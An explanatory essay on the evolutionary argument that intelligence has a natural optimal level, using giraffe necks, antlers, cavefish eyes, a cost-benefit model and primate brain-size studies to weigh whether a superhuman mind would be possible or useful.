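# Intelligence as an evolved trait, and whether a superhuman mind would be of any use

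## What is the argument that intelligence has a natural scale?

The idea that intelligence has a natural scale comes from evolutionary biology. Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which usually enlarges a trait only for as long as this helps its bearers leave offspring. Some writers infer that more intelligence is useful only within a certain range, and that a mind far above that range would be as pointless as a giraffe's neck that reached far above the tallest trees. They mostly direct the argument at predictions of superhuman artificial intelligence, though it would apply equally to drugs or genetic changes that made people much cleverer.

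The argument uses several terms from biology whose technical meanings are narrower than their everyday ones.

### Selection, fitness and the optimum

Natural selection requires differences between individuals, competition among them, and inheritance. The Science Creative Quarterly's *The Giraffe* retells the standard classroom example. Early giraffes had necks of different lengths, and there was too little food for all of them. Those with longer necks survived and bred more often, and their young inherited the longer necks. The average neck grew over many generations because the make-up of the population changed. A six-year-old might wrongly explain this by saying that giraffes lengthened their own necks by stretching, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do Giraffes Have Long Necks?* points out.

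An animal's *fitness* is the number of surviving offspring it can expect over its lifetime. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a chapter on human enhancement, gives this as the simple meaning and adds that biologists sometimes have to count effects on blood relatives too. Because fitness is an expected number, a long-necked giraffe that lightning kills before it breeds was no less fit than its sisters. A *selection pressure* is a feature of the environment, such as a shortage of low leaves, that leads animals with some variants of a trait to have more offspring than animals with others.

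An *adaptation* is a trait that spread or persisted because of some effect it had on fitness, and that effect is the trait's *function*. In the classroom story, the function of the giraffe's long neck is to reach high leaves, though some biologists think it evolved partly because males fight by swinging their necks at one another. A *by-product* is a trait that exists only because it comes along with an adaptation. Hearts spread because they pump blood, and the thumping noise came with them. Traits can also acquire new uses. On the usual account, described in *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999), feathers evolved to keep animals warm and only later served for flight. Selection could not have favoured early feathers for the sake of flying, because a trait's future benefits do not affect whether it spreads now.

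Most adaptations involve a *trade-off*, in which a gain in one trait brings a loss in another. A giraffe has to pump blood about seven feet up from its heart to its head. According to Nautilus' *How Necking Shaped the Giraffe*, this takes a blood pressure up to three times the human level, and the arteries need special supports to withstand it. The *optimum* neck length in a given environment is the one at which an extra centimetre would lose the animal as much fitness as it would gain.

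Evolution can stop lengthening an animal's neck for two different reasons. If there are good leaves at every height, but each extra centimetre puts more strain on the heart, necks stop lengthening when the added strain outweighs the extra food. The neck is then *limited by cost*, even though a longer one would still reach more food. If the trees end at five metres, a neck that reaches six brings almost no extra food, however little strain it adds, so the neck is *limited by benefit*. Measuring necks alone can't distinguish these cases, because in both a longer neck would bring no net advantage. But if long necks came to put less strain on the heart, those limited by cost would start to lengthen again, while those limited by benefit would stay much the same.

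### Intelligence and superintelligence

There is no generally agreed definition of intelligence, but a useful starting point is the capacity to reach goals in varied circumstances. The word "varied" excludes a machine such as Deep Blue, which outplays people at chess but, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes, cannot apply its abilities to unrelated problems. Because the definition does not mention brains, it can be used to compare a crow, a person and a computer. It also leaves open whether intelligence is a single quantity, which some of the writers below dispute.

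*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include dealing with other people and making wise decisions, as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could be a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and it may or may not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

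The standard in this definition is the best human, and not perfection. Several arguments against superintelligence go wrong at this point.

### The four steps

Different writers put the argument differently and few of them set it out in full. In its most complete form it has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is an adaptation.
2. Selection settles an adaptation at the size where further growth stops paying.
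3. Intelligence therefore has a size that fits a need.
4. A mind far beyond that size would have little practical use.

Step 1 is the least contentious, but it establishes less than it may seem to, because intelligence as a whole can be an adaptation even if some abilities within it are not. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a revision of the 2008 chapter, notes that there has been little selection specifically for formal mathematics or literacy, as opposed to more general learning abilities that people can also apply to them. So the human mind already does much that it did not evolve to do, just as birds fly with feathers that probably first evolved for other uses.

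Step 2 is a reasonable working rule with known exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "empirical adaptationism" as the view that natural selection is at work everywhere, is free from constraints, and suffices to explain most traits, which are "locally" optimal. "Locally" means that a trait beats the alternatives within reach, but a far better design may exist that no series of small, immediately useful changes would reach. Bostrom and Sandberg go further and say that evolution routinely falls short of the optimum. A trait may also still be growing when someone measures it.

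The argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3, because "stops paying" covers both of the giraffe cases. If intelligence stopped growing because more of it would have brought too little benefit, then its level fits a need, as a neck fits the height of the trees. If it stopped because human bodies could not support more, its level is very little evidence of how much intelligence would have been useful. Steps 1 and 2 are consistent with either case.

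Step 4 then extends the argument from the needs of the environment in which humans evolved to any need that anyone might have, and it also changes the measure of success. In step 2, a trait succeeds if it leads to more offspring. In step 4, "practical use" ordinarily means helping people get what they want. A vaccine can be very useful in this sense even if its inventor has no more children because of it.

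### Three conclusions that get confused

People who apply evolutionary reasoning to superintelligence may conclude that such a mind cannot exist, that it would require too many resources, or that it would be useless. These claims need different support.

The conclusion that a superhuman mind would be useless depends on all four steps. It also requires step 2 to mean that intelligence is "limited by benefit", because if a trait is limited by its drawbacks, more of it would by definition still have been useful.

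The claim that more intelligence would be too great a burden needs only steps 1 and 2, at least for human beings. Intelligence is an adaptation, and it stopped growing where the burden became too great. Extending the claim to a machine requires the further premise that its builders face the same constraints as the human body did, or others just as severe. The claim also undermines the previous one. The better the evidence that human intelligence stopped growing because of the burden brains place on the body, the weaker the case that more of it would have been pointless.

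The four steps do not show that a superintelligence is impossible, because selection can stop at some size even if something larger could exist. Some aircraft fly faster than sound, for example, although no bird does. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence cannot exist needs a separate premise about all minds, evolved or not, such as that a gain in one ability must always bring a loss in another.

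### Who argues in this way

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why, if better memory or attention is so clearly beneficial, people have not already evolved it. They answered that selection balances competing demands, so improving one ability tends to impair others, and they supported this with evidence from stimulant drugs and from people with exceptional memories. They allow that a domain-general "supermind" is an empirical possibility, but call it extremely unlikely on evolutionary grounds. They do not claim that the human mind is optimal or beyond improvement, and because they were writing about enhancing people with drugs, it would be a stretch to cite them as authorities on machines.

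The neuroscientist Erik Hoel concludes that superintelligent machines are impossible. In a 2017 essay, which he later updated for The Intrinsic Perspective, he traces the disagreement over superintelligence to two pictures of intelligence. In the picture he calls "deistic", intelligence is effectively one variable, with rocks at one end and a god-like machine at the other, and a mind could exist that people couldn't distinguish from an omniscient one. In the "evolutionary" picture, intelligence is adaptation to a small part of the space of all possible problems. Different intelligences coexist as species do, each good at its own work, and none stands at the top of a scale. Hoel believes the evolutionary picture is right, though he says the label "deistic" is not in itself an objection.

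Hoel's main support is an analogy with a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than whatever now lives there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature can be defined but not built, because fitness in one environment comes at the expense of fitness in others. Hoel thinks the same is true of a superintelligence, and he draws a general principle to that effect from the No Free Lunch theorems, which are mathematical results about search methods. He adds that specialists would outcompete any mind that did fairly well at everything. This is the nearest he comes to saying that a general mind would be useless, but the claim is about competition rather than whether anyone would need such a mind.

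The analogy doesn't seem to rule out superintelligence, because the superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own specialty, whereas a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only has to be much better than the best humans in practically every field. One reader of the essay replied similarly that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whether or not there are trade-offs, and that the speed of light limits all machines without preventing them from being very fast by human standards. In a later note to the essay, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well across several tasks, and he expects "general" artificial intelligence equivalent to a human's within his lifetime, but he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

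Hoel was building on the technology writer Kevin Kelly. On his site The Technium, Kelly rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence, with animals on the lower rungs and machines due to climb past people, as a relic of biology before Darwin. He has also asked what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is not the human level itself. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, puts the limit at about the human level, drawing on the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith. Both are discussing how high intelligence can go, not whether more of it would be useful.

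### What their opponents deny

The most direct reply to Hoel and Kelly is *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, by a blogger who writes as Kaura. Kaura concedes that no mind can be best at everything and that trade-offs will eventually limit machines too, but denies that the trade-offs seen in humans are inherent to intelligence. Kaura argues that they come from living tissue and from a history of selection for reproduction, and so do not show where a machine's limits lie.

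Bostrom disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that human intelligence has settled at its proper level. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, he says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks they hold that position because they reached it first, and that they are in no sense optimally adapted to it. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a civilization can begin as soon as some species is just clever enough, the species that begins it need not be much cleverer than that.

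Bostrom and Sandberg have also turned the evolutionary argument into a test, the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. They ask of any proposed enhancement why, if it is an improvement, humans have not already evolved it. They take the question seriously because attempts to improve complicated evolved systems often fail or backfire, but they think it has three kinds of good answer. The environment may have changed, so that an old trade-off is no longer the best one. Engineers may have tools and materials that evolution lacked. Or people may want something other than the most descendants, so a trait can be at its evolutionary optimum and still fall well short of what they would choose. They compare this last case to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can turn a new BMW into a crude rain collector.

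## How does evolution settle the size of a trait?

Selection tends to stop enlarging a trait at its optimum. Whether a larger version would still have been useful depends on how the benefit changes beyond that point. A small model shows how much this matters and why it is easy to miss.

### Two benefit curves

Suppose each unit of a trait lowers an animal's fitness by c, so a trait of size x lowers it by cx. Suppose also that the trait's benefit to fitness is 10 ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the trait then adds about 6.9 units of benefit, whatever its starting size. Each doubling takes twice as many extra units as the last, so returns diminish, but they never reach zero. At size x, a small increase in the trait adds benefit at a rate of 10/x per unit. Net fitness is highest where this rate equals c, which gives an optimal size of x = 10/c.

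Suppose instead that the benefit is 10(1 − e^(−x)). It rises quickly, then levels off toward 10, much as the food gained from a longer neck would level off near the treetops. The marginal benefit is 10e^(−x), so the optimum is x = ln(10/c).

The difference appears when the trait becomes cheaper, for instance when c falls from 1 to 0.1:

| Benefit | Cost per unit (c) | Optimum size | Benefit at the optimum | Benefit minus cost |
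|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ln(x) | 1 | 10 | 23.0 | 13.0 |
| 10 ln(x) | 0.1 | 100 | 46.1 | 36.1 |
| 10(1 − e^(−x)) | 1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| 10(1 − e^(−x)) | 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The trait with the logarithmic benefit becomes ten times as large and its benefit doubles, so it was limited by cost. The trait whose benefit levels off only doubles in size, and its benefit rises by a tenth. Even if it cost nothing, its benefit could never exceed 10, so it was limited by benefit.

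Before the cost fell, a biologist would have found the two species hard to tell apart. In each, an animal with twice the usual amount of the trait would do worse than its neighbours. Its benefit minus cost would be 10.0 rather than 13.0 under the logarithmic formula, and 5.3 rather than 6.7 under the levelling one. Both traits would therefore seem well fitted to some need. To find out which formula each trait followed, the biologist would have to learn how much the trait helps at sizes no living animal has, or wait until its cost changed.

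Real traits probably lie between the two formulas. Biologists rarely know a trait's whole benefit curve, so the evidence in the cases below is mostly indirect.

### The giraffe's neck

In the argument for a natural scale, the giraffe's neck is the standard example of a trait that fits a need. Research on giraffes suggests that the disadvantages of a long neck have influenced its length at least as much as the height of the trees has.

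Every extra metre between an animal's heart and its head raises the blood pressure it needs by about 77 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Adult giraffes have an average pressure of 200 to 250 mmHg, more than twice that of most mammals, and it stays high even when they lower their heads to drink. Seymour and Snelling (2025), in *How long limbs reduce the energetic burden on the heart*, estimated how much energy the heart of a 651 kg giraffe standing 3.88 m tall uses to pump blood at this pressure. They multiplied the giraffe's blood pressure by the volume of blood its heart pumps, then adjusted for heart muscle turning only about 22% of its energy into useful work. They estimated that the left ventricle, the chamber that supplies the body, uses about 16% of all the energy the animal spends at rest, against about 9% in an ordinary mammal of the same weight. The estimate is rough because published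 measurements of how much blood a giraffe's heart pumps range from 18.4 to 71.4 litres a minute. Seymour and Snelling used 41.8, and their result is proportional to that figure.

A giraffe's heart would use even more energy if all the animal's extra height had come from its neck. Seymour and Snelling imagined an "elaffe", with the body and legs of an eland (a large antelope) and a neck long enough to reach as high as a giraffe. It would need a blood pressure of 286 mmHg, and its left ventricle would use 21% of its resting energy. Long legs reduce the energy needed by raising the heart, but they slow the animal down and force it to splay its forelegs when it drinks, which leaves it exposed to lions. The heart could not move up the neck because it has to stay level with the lungs. If it were only 35 cm higher and the lungs stayed in place, the column of blood between them would add enough pressure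 to start forcing fluid into the lungs' air spaces.

Some sauropod dinosaurs had necks estimated at up to 15 m long. Holding such a neck upright would have required a blood pressure of about 1,350 mmHg. Even in a shorter sauropod that needed 750 mmHg, the heart would have used about as much energy as the rest of the body. Seymour and Snelling conclude that the largest sauropods couldn't raise their heads much above their shoulders, and that apparently no land vertebrate has ever carried its head further above its heart than the giraffe does. These animals lived among different plants, so a shared limit at about the same height is better evidence that they faced the same energy demand than that their trees all stopped at that height.

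The benefit of a longer neck is harder to determine, because biologists disagree about what the neck is for. The usual explanation is that it lets giraffes feed at the tops of acacia trees with almost no competition. But according to Nautilus, giraffes are six feet taller than the other animals that compete for leaves, and they do most of their feeding at shoulder height. Defenders of the usual explanation can reply that great height may help mainly when food is short.

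The rival account, that necks grew long because males fight with them, is supported by the finding that longer-necked males win more fights and attract more females. If it is right, males should also have longer necks than females, but *An Exploratory Study into the Influence of Sex on Body Measurements*, which measured culled giraffes, found no significant difference. Williams (2016), in *Giraffe Stature and Neck Elongation*, thinks neither account is fully supported and suggests that height helped giraffes watch for predators, though he concedes that the evidence on giraffe vigilance is sparse. The safest view for now seems to be that feeding and fighting both contributed, a proposal mentioned in *Fossil evidence and stages of elongation of the Giraffa camelopardalis neck*.

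The two accounts differ on when a longer neck would stop helping. If the neck is for feeding, extra length might stop helping at the top of the canopy, or just above the reach of competitors. If it is for fighting, extra length may never stop helping, since a male may always gain by hitting harder than his opponent.

### When the benefit depends on rivals

In *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, the economist Friedman observes that an animal's benefit often depends on other animals' traits as well as its own, unlike in the model. If all other giraffes were twelve feet tall, an eighteen-foot giraffe would have a large supply of leaves to itself. As tall giraffes multiply, they share those leaves and the advantage shrinks, until it only just offsets the extra food and blood pressure that a tall body needs. At that point a slightly shorter giraffe does equally well, so a population can contain a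 range of heights. Friedman applies the same reasoning to people. As the number of clever people grows, more of the work that only they can do is already being done, so one more clever person gains less from being clever.

In Friedman's case a trait becomes less valuable as others acquire it. Fights can work differently, because what matters is having more of the trait than the opponent. Suppose the benefit is 10 ln(x/m), where m is the average size of the trait among an animal's rivals. With c = 1 the best size is still 10, whatever the rivals have. But once every animal has reached 10, x equals m and the benefit is 10 ln(1), or zero. Each animal now gives up 10 units of fitness to stay even with its rivals. If c falls to 0.1, the trait grows to 100 in every animal, and they are no better off than before.

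This complicates the distinction between the two kinds of limit. The trait is limited by cost, because any one animal would gain from having more of it, but none would gain if they all had more. So when a trait is limited by cost, we can conclude only that more of it would have helped an animal against its rivals at the time.

Red deer provide fairly direct evidence that rivals affect the size of a trait. Carranza, Pérez-Barbería and colleagues (2020), in *Social environment modulates investment in sex trait versus lifespan*, studied more than 4,000 males from 56 wild populations in southern Spain, some with much more competition for females than others. Where competition was strong, males had antlers 3.6 cm longer on average than males of the same age and body size elsewhere. Their tooth wear suggested that they were eating more to grow them. Deer cannot replace worn teeth, so these males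 probably have shorter lives.

To rule out other differences between the populations, Carranza and colleagues also kept captive males with either rivals or females while their antlers grew. Those with rivals reached 437 cm on the researchers' measure of antler size, compared with 421 cm for those with females. The difference is small, and it concerns how individual deer grow rather than how a species evolves. But it is hard to explain by any need for antlers in finding food or surviving the winter.

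The extreme case is the Irish elk, an extinct giant deer whose antlers, according to *Cranial Appendages in Ruminants*, spanned up to 3.6 m and weighed 40 kg. In the 1970s the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the antlers were about as large as expected for a deer of that size, because larger species of deer have disproportionately large antlers. The antlers could therefore have been partly a by-product of a big body, although Gould thought it more likely that selection had acted on them as a sexual display.

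Tsuboi, Kopperud and colleagues (2024), in *Antler Allometry, the Irish Elk and Gould Revisited*, tested the idea by calculating antler volume from three-dimensional models, which they built from photographs of 568 museum specimens. The Irish elk's antlers averaged 25.5 litres. That is almost 50% above the trend for its closer relatives, the true deer, but very close to the trend for the whole deer family, and there is no obvious biological reason to prefer one comparison to the other. Antler size also varies considerably independently of body size, which is stronger evidence against a by-product. Among adult Irish elk, larger animals did not reliably have larger antlers, and the European moose has at most half the antler volume expected for its size. Tsuboi and colleagues find it hard to believe that the Irish elk could not have evolved smaller antlers if large ones had been seriously harmful.

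Moen, Pastor and Cohen (1999), in *Antler growth and extinction of Irish elk*, simulated the animal's nutrition day by day and calculated that a male had to deposit 7.6 kg of calcium in his antlers in 150 days, taking some of it from his own skeleton. They suggest that this burden contributed to the species' extinction when the climate cooled and food became scarcer. Tsuboi and colleagues say there is no evidence that the antlers played any part. Moen and colleagues make a good case that the burden was heavy, but we would also expect a heavy burden if competition between males had brought the antlers to their optimal size.

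*A long tail of truth and beauty* describes the classic theory of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, in which females come to prefer a conspicuous trait, such as the peacock's train, and their offspring inherit both the trait and the preference. The trait then grows until the harm to survival outweighs the gain in matings. The gain seems real in peacocks, since *Biomechanics of the Peacock's Display* notes that those with more iridescent eyespots obtain more matings.

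The harm has been harder to find. Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, measured the energy peacocks use to walk or run, and found that birds with trains used less than birds without. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* reviewed studies of predation and found no evidence that a full train makes a peacock more likely to be eaten. Neither result covers the resources needed to grow the feathers or the train's effect on a quick takeoff, so the train may still do substantial harm. It isn't yet clear what stops it from growing longer.

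Some writers think competition for mates also increased human intelligence. If they are right, the height of the trees is not a good comparison for it.

### Eyes and wings that disappeared

The clearest examples of traits limited by their benefit are those that animals have lost. Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes, while members of the same species in surface rivers have normal ones. Eyes of any size are useless in a completely dark cave, so if they have any disadvantage, their optimum size is zero.

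Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that the eyes and the part of the brain that serves them use 15% of the resting energy of a sighted fish weighing 1 g, and 5% in a fish of 8.5 g. A young fish without eyes would therefore save a lot of energy.

Selection for saving energy is only one possible explanation for why cavefish lost their eyes. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) review others in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*. Mutations that damage the eyes do no harm in the dark, so they can accumulate by chance even if they give the fish no advantage. Some genes also affect several traits, and selection for a better sense of taste or touch may have reduced the eyes as a side effect. Cavefish embryos still begin to form eyes, which then degenerate, so any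 important energy saving must come from not maintaining them. Culver and colleagues think that selection and chance have both contributed, and criticise earlier studies for testing only one or the other.

Flight can disappear quickly too. The white-throated rail of Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, lost it in less than 130,000 years, according to *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail*. Birds on islands often have few predators to escape from. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails (Aves: Rallidae)* describes a common pattern in which flight muscles shrink and resources move from the wings to the legs. Some flightless birds also use less energy at rest than related species that fly.

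Unused body parts seem to shrink sooner if they take more energy to maintain. In wild flightless birds, the feathers change more slowly than the muscles, and *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards, Indian Runner Ducks* suggests that this may be partly because feathers take little energy to maintain. Penguins have kept large flight muscles because they use their wings to swim.

These cases support part of the natural-scale argument. A trait can become useless, and selection or chance may then remove it. But eyes that are useless in a cave would be valuable in a river a short distance away, and the penguin's wing became valuable again in water. An observer who knew only the cave would be wrong to conclude that seeing better than a cavefish is never useful.

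### Body size and speed

*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Hills and Hertwig's work, compares intelligence directly to height and suggests that people do not grow to eight feet because most hearts could not pump blood that high. This can only be part of the explanation, because the head of an eight-foot person with normal proportions would be only roughly 15 cm further above the heart than that of someone just under six feet. At 77 mmHg per metre, the heart would need to produce only about 12 mmHg more pressure.

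The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a more general reason in his 1926 essay *On Being the Right Size*. He imagined a giant ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man. The giant would weigh a thousand times as much, but the cross-sectional area of his bones, which determines their strength, would be only a hundred times as great. Each square inch of bone would therefore carry ten times the normal load. A human thigh bone breaks under about that load, so the giant would break his legs when he tried to walk. Haldane concluded that every type of animal has a most convenient size, and that an animal much larger than its relatives must also have a different shape.

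This argument is about the drawbacks of size, although it sounds like one for a natural scale. Haldane's giant fails because his legs break, which doesn't show that great size would be useless to an animal that could support it. Whales, whose weight the water carries, suggest that it wouldn't be. A blue whale can weigh more than 100 tonnes, many times as much as any elephant. Whales also eat different food from land mammals, so this isn't a clean test, but their greater size is roughly what the logarithmic model predicts when a trait's drawbacks shrink.

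Speed is a better comparison for machines, because people have built things that are faster than any animal. A cheetah can run at about 100 kilometres an hour for a short distance. Running at 300 would probably not help it catch much more prey, since it is already faster than the gazelles it chases, so its speed looks close to the limit of usefulness for hunting. Higher speeds are useful for travel, and passengers pay to ride on trains that go 300 kilometres an hour and airliners that go about 900.

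They do so because they use speed for travel rather than for catching gazelles. Even so, the benefit of more speed levels off on any one journey. A trip of 600 km takes six hours at 100 km an hour, two hours at 300 and forty minutes at 900. Tripling the speed again would save only another 27 minutes, and no speed can save more than the original six hours. Faster vehicles were still worth building because they made longer journeys practical, such as crossing an ocean.

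### How well the comparison fits intelligence

The cheetah and the airliner suggest how a trait with many uses might differ from one with few. Consider a series of tasks, each worth up to 10 units of benefit and each ten times as demanding as the one before. If x is the amount of the trait, the easiest task gives a benefit of 10(1 − e^(−x)), the next gives 10(1 − e^(−x/10)), the third gives 10(1 − e^(−x/100)), and so on. An animal that faces only the easiest task gains almost nothing by going beyond x = 5. An animal that faces the whole series gets a total of about 17.4 at x = 10, 27.4 at x = 100 and 37.4 at x = 1,000. Its total benefit grows logarithmically, by about 10 for each tenfold increase in x, even though each task has a point beyond which more of the trait is wasted on it.

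A long neck has few possible uses, and a giraffe can't easily find more. Intelligence may have a more open-ended set of uses. People already apply learning abilities that evolved for other purposes to mathematics and engineering, and they can look for new problems when they have solved the old ones. If so, human intelligence could have stopped increasing because more of it would have helped too little with the tasks of early human life, and it could still be worth increasing now, as speed was.

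Friedman's point about giraffes also applies less well to what clever people produce. A leaf that one giraffe eats is lost to the others, but many people can use the same discovery. Each additional clever person may gain less from their intelligence without everyone else gaining less from it. Selection mostly responds to the gain to the individual and its relatives, so it could stop increasing intelligence well before more of it would stop being useful to people in general.

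All this depends on a long supply of harder problems that are still worth solving. If each task were worth only half as much as the one before, the total value could never exceed 20, and benefit would limit intelligence after all.

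## What need did human intelligence evolve to meet?

If human intelligence has a natural scale, its level should match some task that early humans faced. In 1870 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* that it matched no such task. He thought selection could make an organ only as good as its owner needed, yet hunter-gatherers, whom he called "savages", had skulls almost as large as those of Europeans. On a scale that put the average ape's brain at 10, theirs were 26 and those of "civilized man" were 32.

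Wallace thought that the people he called savages had little use for a brain as large as the human one. He wrote that some of them could count only to three or five, and that they hunted with no more ingenuity than jaguars or wolves. He estimated that a good European mathematician exceeded them in ability by more than a thousand to one, although their brains might differ in size by no more than six to five. He believed a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them, and concluded that some higher power had prepared the human brain in advance for civilization.

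Wallace started from the same premise as the argument for a natural scale, that selection gives a species what it needs and no more. But he concluded that human intelligence was far above that scale. He reached this conclusion because he greatly underrated how much thought a hunting life takes and wrongly assumed that people who did no algebra did little reasoning of any kind.

### The cognitive niche

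*The Cognitive Niche*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), gives a two-part reply to Wallace. Pinker takes the term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who proposed the idea in 1987. Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey evolve speed or armour and plants evolve poisons, while the animals that eat them evolve greater speed or livers that break down poison better. These changes take many generations, but within a lifetime people can devise a trap or a way to soak the poison out of a root, and the prey or plant can respond only by evolving.

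Pinker illustrates this with a hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters filled an armadillo's burrow with smoke, found the other exits by watching where the smoke came out, and sealed them. They dug several holes but missed the animal. One man then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was. He laid the vine along the ground to mark the place, and they dug straight down to the armadillo.

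On this account, practical knowledge, language and cooperation between unrelated people each made the others more useful. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish can still fish, so people can do each other a valuable favour by sharing knowledge and lose little by it. Practical knowledge also takes a long time to acquire. Pinker cites figures showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies produce less food than they eat until the age of 18, and that their output does not peak until 32.

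The other part of the reply explains how a mind that evolved for hunting could do science. Pinker thinks people extend their concepts of space and force to new subjects by metaphor. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a traffic light went from green to red. The logic carries over too, since the messenger is no longer in Paris and the light is no longer green. In the same way, people who can work out that a door would have stayed shut if nobody had pushed it can reason about causes in general. Pinker points out that much of science consists of reasoning about causes and about quantities that change.

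He supports this with children's mistakes, such as saying they "putted" part of a sleeve blue, and with experiments in which a spatial task interfered with people's thinking about time and possession. He also says abstract reasoning doesn't come easily to people. Their untaught ideas about physics, for instance, resemble a medieval theory more than Newton's.

Pinker's account is a good answer to Wallace, but it is difficult to test because only one species has entered the niche. He proposes looking in the human genome for signs of selection on genes that mainly affect intelligence, language or social behaviour. One of his examples is *ASPM*, which shows such signs and causes an abnormally small brain when it mutates. But we would expect the same signs if selection had simply favoured larger brains, one of the alternatives he wants to exclude. He also argues from the obvious value of science,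 organisations and communication today, but much of that value has little to do with leaving descendants.

Pinker defines the cognitive niche as the opportunity that any environment offers to someone who understands its causes and effects, so the niche does not imply one fixed level of need for intelligence. A band that already caught enough game in its own valley would have gained little from better traps, but people who moved to the Arctic needed kayaks and harpoons. More intelligence could therefore keep helping as people found new uses for it.

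### Finding food and living in groups

Other explanations focus on a narrower selection pressure. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed, in very general terms, that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. Primate researchers usually apply this idea to food. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* describes a view that early primates fed on insects, nectar and flowers among small branches. These foods are high in calories but unpredictable in supply. Fruit is also harder to find than leaves, so if finding food was the main pressure, fruit-eaters should have larger brains than leaf-eaters.

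The psychologist Robin Dunbar proposes instead that intelligence evolved to meet the demands of social life. According to his *social brain hypothesis*, primates live in groups for protection against predators, and keeping these groups together takes a lot of brainpower. An animal has to remember, for example, who is allied with whom and whom it can trust. Species that live in larger groups should then have larger brains, and especially a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

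Both predictions have support, because studies of primates have reached different results. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, suspected that the results differed because of the choice of variables. They tested all 63 combinations of six possible influences on brain size, so that each influence appeared in 32 statistical models. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, criticised most earlier work for assuming that brains adapt instantly to a new way of life, and used a model in which adaptation can take millions of years. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, reanalysed an older comparison between pairs of species. All three studies allowed for body size, since larger animals have larger brains.

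| Study | Primates compared | Part measured | What went with a larger brain or neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar (1992) | 38 genera | Neocortex | Larger groups |
| DeCasien and colleagues (2017) | 144 species | Whole brain | Eating fruit, but not group size |
| Wartel and colleagues | 40 species | Whole brain | Eating fruit in 26 of 32 models; more females in the group in 4 of 32 |
| Wartel and colleagues | 40 species | Neocortex | Eating fruit in none of 32 models; more females in the group in all 32 |
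| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 species | Whole brain | Not living mainly on leaves; some mating systems; slightly smaller groups |
| Dunbar (2026) | Up to 31 pairs of species | Whole brain | Larger groups and more fruit |

Researchers disagree partly because body size alone explains most of the variation in primate brain size, which leaves little for other influences to explain. Grabowski and colleagues estimate its share at about 80%, and Wartel and colleagues at more than 90%. Small changes in the data can then change which other effects are statistically significant. When Wartel and colleagues updated the figures on diet and other influences that DeCasien's team had used, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they substituted a different set of brain measurements, the effect of group size became significant.

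Which account the data support also depends on how we measure the brain. Data from the same 40 species support the foraging account if we measure the whole brain, and the social account if we measure the neocortex. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, similarly found across 44 published analyses that sociality was associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body. *To Merge or not* cites evidence that absolute brain size is the better guide to a primate's cognitive abilities, which slightly favours the social account.

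Dunbar's best-known claim, that humans naturally live in groups of about 150, has held up less well. He predicted that number from the relation between neocortex and group size. Wartel and colleagues used newer data, allowed for how closely species are related, and got 22. Neither number means much, because the 95% prediction interval ran from almost zero to about 310 million.

In his 2026 paper, Dunbar argues that his critics have confused what makes a large brain useful with what makes it possible. He thinks the danger from predators led some primates to form larger groups, larger groups required larger brains, and fruit supplied the energy. Across his pairs of species, differences in relative brain size correlated with differences in group size (r = 0.61) and, more weakly, with differences in how much fruit they ate (r = 0.42). This fits his account, but comparisons between living species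 are weak evidence about the order in which these changes happened. Fossils are better evidence of the order, and they show that the brains of human ancestors grew rapidly from about 2.5 million years ago, but they do not preserve group size.

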